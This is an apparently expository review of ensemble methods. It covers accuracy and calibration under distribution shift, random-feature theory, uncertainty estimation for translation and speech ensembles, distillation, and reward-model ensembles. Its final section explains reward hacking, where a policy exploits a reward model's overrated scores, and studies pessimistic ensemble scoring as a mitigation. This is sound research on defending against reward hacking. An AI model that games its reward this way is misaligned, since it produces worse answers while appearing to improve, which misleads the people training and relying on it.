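Earlier researchers had found that an image classifier's accuracy on familiar images often predicts its accuracy on a shifted test set very closely. An ensemble would be unusually robust if it did better on the shifted set than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar images. Abe and colleagues tested for this by comparing ensembles of four networks with many single networks, including 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies.

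They found that ensembles did better under shift than their own members, but only by about as much as their better scores on familiar images predicted. One straight line through all the networks and ensembles, relating error on ImageNet to error on ImageNetV2, accounted for 99.5% of the variation in ImageNetV2 error. The same kind of line accounted for 98.9% of the variation in log loss and in Brier score. Ensembles that mixed different designs followed the same trend, as did dropout and other methods that imitate an ensemble with one network.

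The evidence on calibration is weaker. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the line accounted for only 11% of the variation in a squared version of the calibration error. The ordinary calibration error showed no clear trend on any dataset. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles were somewhat better calibrated than single networks with similar calibration on CIFAR-10.

These results seem to conflict with the control experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, in which doubling the number of filters did not help under medium to strong distortion. But that experiment tested only one larger network, on one dataset with synthetic distortions, whereas Abe and colleagues relied mainly on new collections of photographs. Under strong synthetic distortion, Abe and colleagues found that some single networks deviated from the trend line, although the results for single networks and ensembles still overlapped heavily. The evidence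 that a larger network can replace an ensemble is therefore strongest for natural shifts and less certain for the strong distortions where ensembles did best in 2019.

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. The choice between the two may depend on available memory and computation.

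### Why averaging and widening have similar effects

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) helps explain these results using a simpler kind of model. Random-feature models work like networks whose hidden units keep their random initial weights while only the last layer learns. Such a model is overparameterised when it has more features, $D$, than training examples, $N$. Many choices of last-layer weights then fit every example exactly, and training picks the solution with the smallest weights.

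Dern and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the average of infinitely many overparameterised models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. This also suggests what happens with a limited number of features. Models of any overparameterised width have the same average prediction, so they differ only in how far a single model strays from it. Theory and experiments suggest that this variance is roughly $c/D$ for some constant $c$. Averaging $M$ independent models divides it by $M$:

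$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{c}{D} = \frac{c}{MD}$$

A single model with all $MD$ features has the same variance as the ensemble, so it should have about the same error. This result does not hold for models with fewer features than examples. Averaging those models has a similar effect to penalising large weights, which can improve predictions in a way that widening a single model without a penalty does not.

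Dern and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on 12,000 records of Californian house prices. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights had about the same error. Contrary to the theory, the errors of two large ensembles were more alike than those of two large single networks. Dern and colleagues suspect that training is less stable for large single networks but did not investigate further. If so, an ensemble has a practical advantage even when its average error is no lower.

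Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, divide a fixed number of random features among $K$ models and tune a penalty on large weights separately for each arrangement. They find that a single model ($K = 1$) always has the lowest error. Averaging reduces the variance due to the random features but cannot remove the error that all the smaller models share. Overparameterised ensembles have nearly as low an error as the single model, because their error depends mainly on the total number of features.

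These theorems also give a meaning to disagreement in such models. If $h(x)$ is the prediction of one model and $h_\infty(x)$ that of the infinitely wide one, which is also the average, then

$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\bigr]$$

The disagreement among the ensemble's members equals the expected squared change in the prediction if the model became infinitely wide. This result agrees with what Abe and colleagues had measured in neural networks.

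Whether it also measures epistemic uncertainty depends on the features. If they follow bell curves, Dern and colleagues find that

$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = \frac{r^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

Here $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ measures the size of the learned function. Ranking inputs by disagreement therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the Gaussian process's variance, but the amount of disagreement depends on the width. With the same six training examples, going from 200 to 400 features roughly halves the disagreement, because the denominator rises from 193 to 393. With ReLU features, which are closer to those in real networks, even the ranking can differ from the Gaussian process's.

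Jain and Bates found that the seeds cause most of the epistemic uncertainty, which they say explains why ensembles succeed. In the random-feature models, the effect of the seed fades as width grows, while the effect of the data remains. The two results are compatible because Jain and Bates measured networks of particular sizes.

### Disagreement between ensembles

Averaging also hides disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, considers a user who trains several deep ensembles and measures how much their pooled predictions differ. The proof that this disagreement vanishes as each ensemble grows has four steps:

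1. Train $S$ ensembles of $M$ networks each, all with the same procedure and data but independent seeds.
2. Split the disagreement among all $SM$ networks into two parts, the disagreement between the ensembles' pooled predictions and the average disagreement within an ensemble. For mutual information, the two parts add up exactly to the total.
3. Let $M$ grow. By the law of large numbers, the pooled prediction of every ensemble approaches the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. The average entropy of its members also settles at a fixed value, so the disagreement within each ensemble approaches a limit, $I$.
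4. The total disagreement approaches the same limit, since all $SM$ networks together are just a larger sample of the same kind. The disagreement between ensembles is the total minus the part within them, so it approaches $I - I = 0$.

The four members with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 have a disagreement of 0.495 nats. If they are split into two pairs, each with one high and one low probability, both pairs have a pooled prediction of 0.5, so all of the disagreement is within the pairs. If members with the same probability are paired instead, all of it is between the pairs, but a large random ensemble is very unlikely to be so one-sided. The variance between the pooled predictions of ensembles with $M$ members falls as $1/M$, so ensembles of 12 have a twelfth of the variance between single networks.

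Kirsch tested this with 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, identified as Wide-ResNet-28-1 in the text and as ResNet-50 in a figure caption. Kirsch grouped the networks into 24 ensembles of one, then 12 of two, and so on up to two of 12. As the ensembles grew, disagreement between them on SVHN's images of house numbers fell, and it became slightly worse at separating those images from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch points out that even this small decline is enough to lose the advantage over simpler methods, such as using one network's confidence.

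Part of the fall must have come from having fewer ensembles to compare, since two ensembles can disagree by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Kirsch's experiment on a simple curve avoided this problem by comparing ten ensembles at every size, from one network to 64. Disagreement still fell as the ensembles grew, even far from the training points. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, showed the same pattern.

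In these experiments, a user could recover the lost disagreement by treating all the networks as one large ensemble, which is not possible if the averaging happens inside a single network.

### Averaging inside wide networks

Each unit in a wide network adds up signals from many units in the layer below, and many image classifiers also average over different parts of the image before they make a prediction. Kirsch conjectures that a wide network might therefore contain many different partial solutions and output something like their average. An ensemble of such networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less as they became wider.

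Following an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks, at a range of network widths, on MNIST's handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The last column gives the chance that a random picture of clothing causes more disagreement among the networks than a random digit does.

| Units in the two hidden layers | Accuracy on digits (%) | Mean disagreement on digits (nats) | Mean disagreement on clothing (nats) | Chance of ranking clothing higher |
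|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 32 | 98.0 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 256 and 128 | 98.6 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 512 and 256 | 98.5 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 2,048 and 1,024 | 98.7 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 8,192 and 4,096 | 98.5 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

From the narrowest networks to the widest, disagreement on clothing fell by half while accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement on digits fell even further, so the average for clothing rose from almost six times the average for digits to more than eleven times, and disagreement became slightly better at distinguishing the two. Wider networks would not hurt a program that sorts images by disagreement, but one with a fixed threshold of, say, 0.15 nats would probably miss many more pictures of clothing. Users therefore need to choose a new threshold whenever they change the size of the network.

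Detection does not always remain as good as it did here. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found much worse detection in wider networks of the same simple type trained on CIFAR-10.

### Recovering disagreement from one network

If a wide network contains many partial solutions, it should be possible to separate them. Kirsch took one MNIST network with hidden layers of 4,096 and 2,048 units and searched for ten smaller networks inside it. Each keeps some rows and columns of the original weight matrices, unchanged, and drops the rest. The search favoured networks that classified the training digits well and overlapped as little as possible.

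The ten networks extracted from a single training run disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width, though networks of that width disagreed little compared with narrower ones. The entropy of the extracted networks' pooled prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the intact network's prediction.

Kirsch needed no search with large pretrained image classifiers. Removing the final averaging step gives a separate prediction for each part of the image, up to 49 in the residual networks, and the disagreement among these predictions can be used as an uncertainty score. In the residual networks, accepting only images with low disagreement generally gave better accuracy and log loss than accepting only images for which the original network's prediction had low entropy, but calibration was worse. The advantage mostly disappeared after temperature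 scaling.

These experiments show that one can extract networks that disagree with each other from a single large network. Kirsch acknowledges that they do not establish that internal averaging causes the fall in disagreement. The search on MNIST rewarded differences between the selections, so it may have created some of the disagreement it found.

### The limit of infinite width

There is also a theoretical reason to expect less disagreement in wide networks. As width grows without limit, a network trained with suitable initial weights and a suitable learning rate behaves like a simpler model that depends on a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel. Kirsch writes that every random start then leads to the same predictions, so the members of an ensemble cannot disagree. The condition on the initial weights matters because Young found that networks which fit their data exactly can still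 disagree to a degree that reflects the size of those weights. Kirsch calls the connection between this theory and internal averaging speculative.

The image classifiers that Fort and colleagues studied were far from this limit, since networks from separate starts labelled many images differently. But networks of ordinary size can also disagree too little. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected items, converge to very similar functions. Under distribution shift, their errors grew but their predictions stayed similar, and pooling improved log loss by less than 3%. On one of the datasets, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty achieved a better log loss, so the networks' close agreement on that dataset was a sign of shared error.

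## Ensembles of translation and speech recognition models

An image classifier gives a probability to every class, so computing an ensemble's entropy or disagreement takes a few sums. A translation model also picks each token from a fixed list, but its output is a whole sentence, and there are too many possible sentences to sum over. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked out which measures of uncertainty remain practical and tested them on ensembles of translation and speech recognition models.

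A vocabulary of $K$ tokens allows $K^L$ different sequences of $L$ tokens. For 30,000 tokens and a sentence of 20, that is

$$30{,}000^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{89}$$

The probability of one sequence is easy to compute, but the entropy of the pooled prediction, $-\sum_{\mathbf y} \bar p(\mathbf y)\ln \bar p(\mathbf y)$, is a sum over all the sequences $\mathbf y$. A computer that scored a trillion sequences per second would need about $10^{70}$ years to finish it. The members' entropies and their mutual information require sums of the same size, so no term in the usual split of uncertainty can be computed exactly in practice.

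### Tokens, sequences and length

Once the preceding tokens are fixed, predicting the next one is ordinary classification with $K$ classes, and all the usual measures are exact. They describe only one position, though, and someone deciding whether to trust a translation needs a figure for the whole sentence. The chain rule of entropy connects the two levels:

$$H(\mathbf y) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(y_l\,|\,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})\bigr]$$

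The entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies at its positions, each averaged over all the text the model might have written before that position. There are far too many possibilities to list, but a sample can give an estimate.

Longer sequences tend to have more entropy because it is summed over more tokens. At 0.5 nats per token, a sentence of 10 tokens has 5 nats and one of 40 has 20. Malinin and Gales therefore divide every uncertainty measure by the sequence's length. To test this, they ranked outputs by uncertainty and computed the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% if the ranking puts the worst outputs first and 0% if it is no better than a random order. Dividing by length raised the ratio from 30.7% to 46.6% for translations from English to German, and from 26.6% to 66.8% for transcripts of meetings.

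Dividing by the number of tokens can also remove useful information. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) used the entropy of single language models to predict which of their answers to mathematics problems were wrong. For a Llama model on the MATH500 problems, the chance that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one was 0.866 when entropy was summed over tokens, but only 0.390 when it was averaged per token. Wrong answers there were usually longer, so length itself was a good predictor. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems where length predicted little, the average did slightly better than the sum for two of the four models.

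### Two estimates of entropy

Both of Malinin and Gales's estimates start by drawing $S$ sequences from the pooled prediction. The first uses only the probability of each sequence drawn:

$$\hat H_1 = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L_s}\ln \bar p(\mathbf y_s)$$

The second follows the same sequences but computes the entropy over the full vocabulary at every position, written $H_{s,l}$ for position $l$ of sequence $s$:

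$$\hat H_2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\frac{H_{s,1}+H_{s,2}+\dots+H_{s,L_s}}{L_s}$$

Suppose three tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first estimate adds the negative log-probability of the chosen token, which is 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30 nats and averages 0.80 over many draws. The second adds the entropy of the distribution, which is 0.80 nats whichever token is chosen, so it is steadier when there are few samples. The first reflects the tokens actually chosen, which helps when judging a particular translation.

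Translation programs usually use beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial sequences at each step, rather than drawing sequences at random. Malinin and Gales kept five for translation and 20 for speech recognition, and weighted each finished sequence by its probability. The resulting uncertainty estimates don't require generating extra sequences, because they reuse the ensemble's normal output, but they leave out everything outside the beam.

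### Reverse mutual information

For whole sequences, the mutual information between member and answer is

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf y\sim p_m}\left[\ln\frac{p_m(\mathbf y)}{\bar p(\mathbf y)}\right]$$

Each term is an average over sequences that member $m$ generates on its own. Ordinary ensemble decoding generates sequences from the pooled prediction instead, so a user with ten members would need ten more rounds of decoding. A shortcut averages the token-level mutual information along the pooled sequences. This requires no extra decoding, but it does not converge to the true value however many samples the user draws, because the beginnings of the sequences come from the pooled distribution rather than from each member's own.

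Malinin and Gales's solution is a new measure, reverse mutual information, which exchanges the two distributions:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf y\sim \bar p}\left[\ln\frac{\bar p(\mathbf y)}{p_m(\mathbf y)}\right]$$

All the sequences now come from the pooled prediction, which averages the members' token probabilities. Every member has therefore already computed its probabilities for the tokens in these sequences, and only some logarithms and another average are left to compute.

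Reverse mutual information gives more weight than mutual information to confident disagreement between members. If four members give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, mutual information is 0.495 nats and reverse mutual information is 0.830. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, both are 0.020. However, reverse mutual information does not equal total uncertainty minus the members' average entropy, so it cannot be used to split the total into two parts.

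### Averaging tokens or whole sequences

Pooling is also ambiguous for sequences. Suppose one member gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. Averaging the probabilities of the whole sequence gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{2} = 0.41$$

while averaging at each token and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Whole-sequence averaging assumes that a single member generated the entire sequence, so the first token is evidence about which member it was. After that token, the first member is nine times as likely as the second to have generated the sequence, and the probability of the next token is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying by the first token's probability, 0.5, gives 0.41 again. Token-by-token averaging does not use this evidence and weights the members equally at every position. Only whole-sequence averaging is consistent with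 the Bayesian theory behind the sequence-level measures.

Malinin and Gales compared the two on deep ensembles. They trained ten translation models on the 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs of WMT'17, ten on the 40.8 million English–French pairs of WMT'14, and six speech recognition models on 960 hours of audiobooks from LibriSpeech. A higher BLEU score means a translation matches a human reference more closely, and a lower word error rate means a transcript has fewer mistakes.

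| Test | Single network | Whole-sequence averaging | Token-by-token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (BLEU) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| English–French (BLEU) | 45.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings (word error rate, %) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| LibriSpeech, difficult recordings (word error rate, %) | 14.7 | 12.6 | 11.3 |

Token-by-token averaging did better in every row, though only slightly in translation. Four to six translation models, or two to three speech models, gave most of the improvement over a single network.

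Malinin and Gales suggest that token-by-token averaging helps beam search because the search makes its decisions token by token. That cannot be the whole explanation, since this averaging also had lower log loss on the reference texts, which involve no search. On the difficult recordings, the loss was 0.48 per token, compared with 0.58 for whole-sequence averaging. Another reason is that token-by-token averaging gives a correct sequence a higher probability when different members do well on different tokens. If one member gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, whole-sequence averaging gives the pair a probability of 0.09, while token-by-token averaging gives it 0.25. The lower log loss suggests that members often differed in this way.

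In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on averaging the probabilities that language models give to whole sequences. If a program samples its answer from the equal average, its chance of being right is the average of the members' chances, so it can't beat the best member. The limit does not apply to a program that looks for the most probable answer. Suppose three members each give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and give the other 0.6 to a single wrong answer, which is different for each member. Each member alone would choose wrongly, but in the average the right answer has 0.4 and each wrong one has 0.2.

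Chan and colleagues got higher accuracy by multiplying two models' probabilities, or taking the smaller one, than by averaging them. The result of multiplying also depends on whether one combines the probabilities of single tokens or of whole strings. They gave the language model GPT-2 the beginnings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two predictions. Multiplying token by token gave more probability to vague endings such as "a great guy", and less to "Carl Sagan", than multiplying the probabilities of whole strings.

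### Finding errors

Malinin and Gales tested whether uncertainty could reveal bad outputs by computing the prediction rejection ratio for each ensemble's best translation or transcript. The table gives this ratio, in percent, for token-by-token ensembles. The first two columns use the two estimates of total uncertainty, and the mutual information column uses the approximation that needs no extra computation.

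| Test | Total, chosen tokens only | Total, full vocabulary | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 65.9 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| LibriSpeech, difficult | 71.7 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| Meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| English–German | 45.8 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| English–French | 39.0 | 25.9 | 29.8 | 32.4 |

Total uncertainty from the chosen tokens was best in every test. Disagreement among the members leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. An unclear recording, for example, can cause mistakes even when all the members agree about how unclear it is. The gap between the first two columns is largest in translation, where several words may fit equally well. This raises the full-vocabulary estimate even if the chosen word is fine.

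The ratios for translation are also low because BLEU can give a good translation a low score for using different words from the reference. Errors are easier to define in speech recognition, so Malinin and Gales also tried to detect individual wrong tokens in the transcripts. On the clean recordings, where 3.8% of tokens were wrong, the average precision was 36.3% with the chosen token's probability, 34.7% with entropy and 32.7% with mutual information.

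*Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, reports a similar result for disagreement between different speech models. On a small test set, this disagreement did not consistently identify doubtful words better than the scores of a single model, Whisper. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain could still catch 35% of the errors, excluding words the system had missed.

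### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement was much more useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in translation. The table gives the chance, in percent, that an unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a familiar one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing, and below 50 the ensemble is usually more certain about the unfamiliar input. The translation results are for the English–German ensemble.

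| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: difficult recordings | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Speech: meetings | 97.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Speech: French | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Translation: transcripts of spoken English | 74.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Translation: English with scrambled tokens | 82.7 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Translation: French sentences | 21.7 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
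| Translation: German sentences | 34.9 | 76.1 | 89.2 |

In speech recognition, the choice of measure hardly mattered. A recording carries information about the speaker, the language and the background noise, and it has only one correct transcript, so a model that can't transcribe it reliably has high total uncertainty. In translation, even a familiar sentence has many acceptable translations, so total uncertainty is high on ordinary inputs.

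The English–German ensemble often copied French and German sentences word for word into its output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was misleadingly lower for them than for English sentences. The members still differed in how confidently they copied, and reverse mutual information captured this difference. Using only the best sequence in the beam, rather than all five, reduced detection of German sentences from 89.2% to 76.0%.

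This differs from what Abe and colleagues later found in image classifiers, where disagreement added almost nothing to the members' average uncertainty. Here total uncertainty ranked many inputs in the wrong order, while disagreement ranked them correctly. But disagreement also failed when the members were all too prone to copying. For German sentences given to the English–French ensemble, which had about nine times as much training data as the English–German one, total uncertainty scored 14.5%, mutual information 38.9% and reverse mutual information 67.8%.

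Another test supports copying as the cause. Malinin and Gales gave the English–German ensemble fixed output text, instead of letting it write its own, and measured its uncertainty about that text. Total uncertainty detected the unfamiliar pairs 98.9% of the time when the source was German and the output English, so that the output could not be a copy, but only 11.3% of the time when both were German.

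Comparing the members' finished translations was less effective. In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) had used dropout to recognise Dutch sentences given to a German–English translator. Malinin and Gales applied a measure from that line of work, the BLEU differences between members' translations, to their own English–German ensemble. The measure scored 46.8% on French sentences and 36.1% on German ones, and it requires a separate round of decoding for every member.

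Training ten large models takes a lot of compute, so Malinin and Gales also tried an ensemble of ten copies saved during the last part of a single training run. The copies reached a BLEU of 29.3 on English–German, compared with 28.8 for the single network and 30.1 for the deep ensemble. Their reverse mutual information detected German sentences 82.3% of the time and scrambled English 94.7% of the time. The copies therefore kept most of the deep ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though copies from one run usually make similar predictions.

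A single model can detect some unfamiliar inputs without measuring disagreement between models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) averaged the internal numbers that an English–French translation model uses to represent a sentence, then measured whether this average was closer to those of the training sentences or to those of a broad collection of other text. On Reddit comments, this distance detected unfamiliar inputs 94.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the average log loss of the model's own output. On legal texts it scored only 38.9%, perhaps because their vocabulary overlapped heavily with the training data. The translation experiments did not include an ensemble for comparison, so they do not show which approach is better.

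### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Saving copies from one training run reduces the computation needed for training, but every member still has to run for each token of a translation. Distillation avoids this by training one network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's pooled predictions. An ordinary student outputs only one distribution per token, so it cannot show how much the members disagree. Ensemble distribution distillation instead trains the student to output a distribution over the members' possible predictions.

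Distilling an ensemble into a single student model was difficult with a large vocabulary. The student usually predicted a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole lists of class probabilities. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) found that with 40,000 tokens, training did not begin to converge. The thousands of very unlikely tokens dominated the updates, so the student never learned the few likely ones properly. They solved this with a different loss and a simplified target that keeps the ensemble's pooled prediction and the overall amount of disagreement among its members.

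Their student model learned from ten English–German models and reached a BLEU score of 29.5, compared with 30.1 for the ensemble. Using reverse mutual information, it detected scrambled English almost as well as the ensemble, at 97.1% compared with 97.4%. It was worse at detecting German sentences, at 70.9% compared with 82.4%, and French ones, at 60.1% compared with 73.6%. The student therefore lost much of the signal that had made the ensemble useful for detecting copying.

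Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, modelled the raw scores before the softmax instead of the probabilities. For each token in the vocabulary, their student outputs a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, which define a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with long tails. If a member's score is $z$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

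$$\frac{|z-\mu|}{\sigma} + \ln\sigma$$

If five members' scores for a token are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the best centre is 3 and the best width is the scores' average distance from it, 1.2. Training combines this loss with ordinary distillation. To translate, the student applies the softmax to the centres, which takes one pass per token. To estimate disagreement, it draws several sets of scores from its curves and treats each set as a different member's prediction.

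Fathullah and colleagues tested this on English–German translation. To save computation, they trained the students in the table to learn from a snapshot ensemble, five copies of a model saved during one extended training run. The last three columns show how well mutual information detects unfamiliar English texts, as a percentage.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Relative training time | BLEU | Medical texts | Reddit comments | Encyclopedia articles |
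|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 60.9 | 1 | 25.85 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble of five | 304.5 | 5 | 26.72 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Snapshot ensemble of five | 304.5 | 1.5 | 26.54 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary student | 60.9 | about 2 | 27.02 | – | – | – |
| Laplace student | 77.8 | about 2 | 27.08 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 |

The Laplace student translated at least as well as the deep ensemble with about a quarter of the weights. It also detected all three kinds of text better, although no model beat guessing on the encyclopedia articles. With larger models for English–Russian, the Laplace student scored 26.71 BLEU and the deep ensemble 26.81, and detection of the encyclopedia articles rose from 60.3% to 70.2%.

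If a student model measures disagreement better than the ensemble it was trained to imitate, imitation probably doesn't fully explain its performance. Fathullah and colleagues fitted Laplace curves directly to the deep ensemble's raw scores, without training a student. Detection rose from 61.9% to 72.1% on medical texts and from 44.0% to 55.4% on encyclopedia articles, but fell from 63.7% to 56.1% on Reddit comments. Much of the improvement therefore came from replacing five sets of scores with a smooth curve.

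Sentence length was another factor. The deep ensemble's total uncertainty was lower for longer sentences, and the medical and encyclopedia sentences were longer on average than the familiar news sentences. The Laplace student's total uncertainty hardly depended on length.

These gains do not show that one network can preserve the disagreement between separately trained members, because every student that modelled disagreement in these tests learned from a snapshot ensemble. Fathullah and colleagues also did not test sentences in the wrong language, on which the earlier student had lost the most.

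## Ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from one language model

Malinin and Gales trained each member of their translation ensembles from its own random initialization. Pretraining a large language model takes far more compute than training a translation model like theirs, so members of a language model ensemble usually share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning. Researchers have studied the effect of this shared pretraining most closely in reward models.

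### What a reward model does

A reward model is a language model that scores answers. Its developers take a pretrained model, replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tune the result on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

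$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88. Training minimises the log loss of the recorded choices.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a second language model writes $n$ answers and the program returns the one with the highest reward score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusts the second model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

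Both procedures favour answers that the reward model overrates. If one answer in 64 gets three extra points by mistake, it will probably win. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overrating of the best of $K$ answers is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

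This is 2.9$\sigma$ for 64 answers and 4.3$\sigma$ for 12,500. Reinforcement learning also causes a distribution shift, because the answers become less and less like those that people compared. Eventually the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. A reliable estimate of uncertainty would let training avoid doubtful scores.

An uncertainty estimate could also show which comparisons are worth paying people to make. Gleave and Irving calculate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) that making 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work.

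### Choosing which comparisons to label

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned all their ensemble members from one pretrained model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher with a design close to GPT-2's. The main version had 417 million weights. Each member started with its own random last layer and trained on its own random half of the data, with each example in that half given double weight. The task was to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people had preferred.

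The active-learning test allowed 4,096 labels. For each one, the program drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and picked one by one of four rules:

- at random
- the comparison with the predicted probability closest to 50%
- the comparison with the highest score from one randomly chosen member
- the comparison on which the members' probabilities had the largest variance

None of the other three rules was significantly better than random choice. But in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, choosing by ensemble variance reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

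The pooled predictions were well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include. This is compatible with the failure because people often disagree about which summary is better, so much of the uncertainty may be aleatoric.

To test whether disagreement between members tracked error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from it, trained ensembles on some of them, and measured each prediction's error as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' variance and this error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's variance accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

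Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from one model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to the pretrained model, which also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested pretraining several language models instead, but had not tried it. They also tested only one task, on which random choice may be hard to beat.

### Pessimistic scores

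Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used ensembles to make the score itself more cautious. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest score from any member
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance

Suppose four members score three answers, and the true quality is known. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

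| Answer | Members' scores | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.475 |
| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.095 |

Between A and B, one member's mistake is enough to give A the higher mean, but B is higher on both pessimistic scores. If C is also available, it scores highest under all three rules, although it is the worst answer.

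Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression:

$$-\beta\,\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e^{-r_m/\beta}\Bigr)$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the worst case. Keeping only the first two terms of the expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to $\beta = 1$. At these values, the full expression gives A a score of 1.28, but the two-term version gives 0.50, which is lower than any member's score. The variance penalises an unusually high score as heavily as an unusually low one.

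Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights as the "gold" standard of true quality because it was cheaper than human judgment. This model also labeled the training comparisons. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on identical data with different seeds. In the main experiments, each member had 44 million weights.

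In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules gave a higher final gold score than the average for single reward models. The gain was up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). The pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The percentages overstate the gain on a typical prompt. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single reward model's on about 58% of prompts, and the win rates for the three rules were within half a percentage point of one another. Pessimism mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the win rate with reward models of 1.3 billion weights each was 56% for the mean and 63% for the variance penalty.

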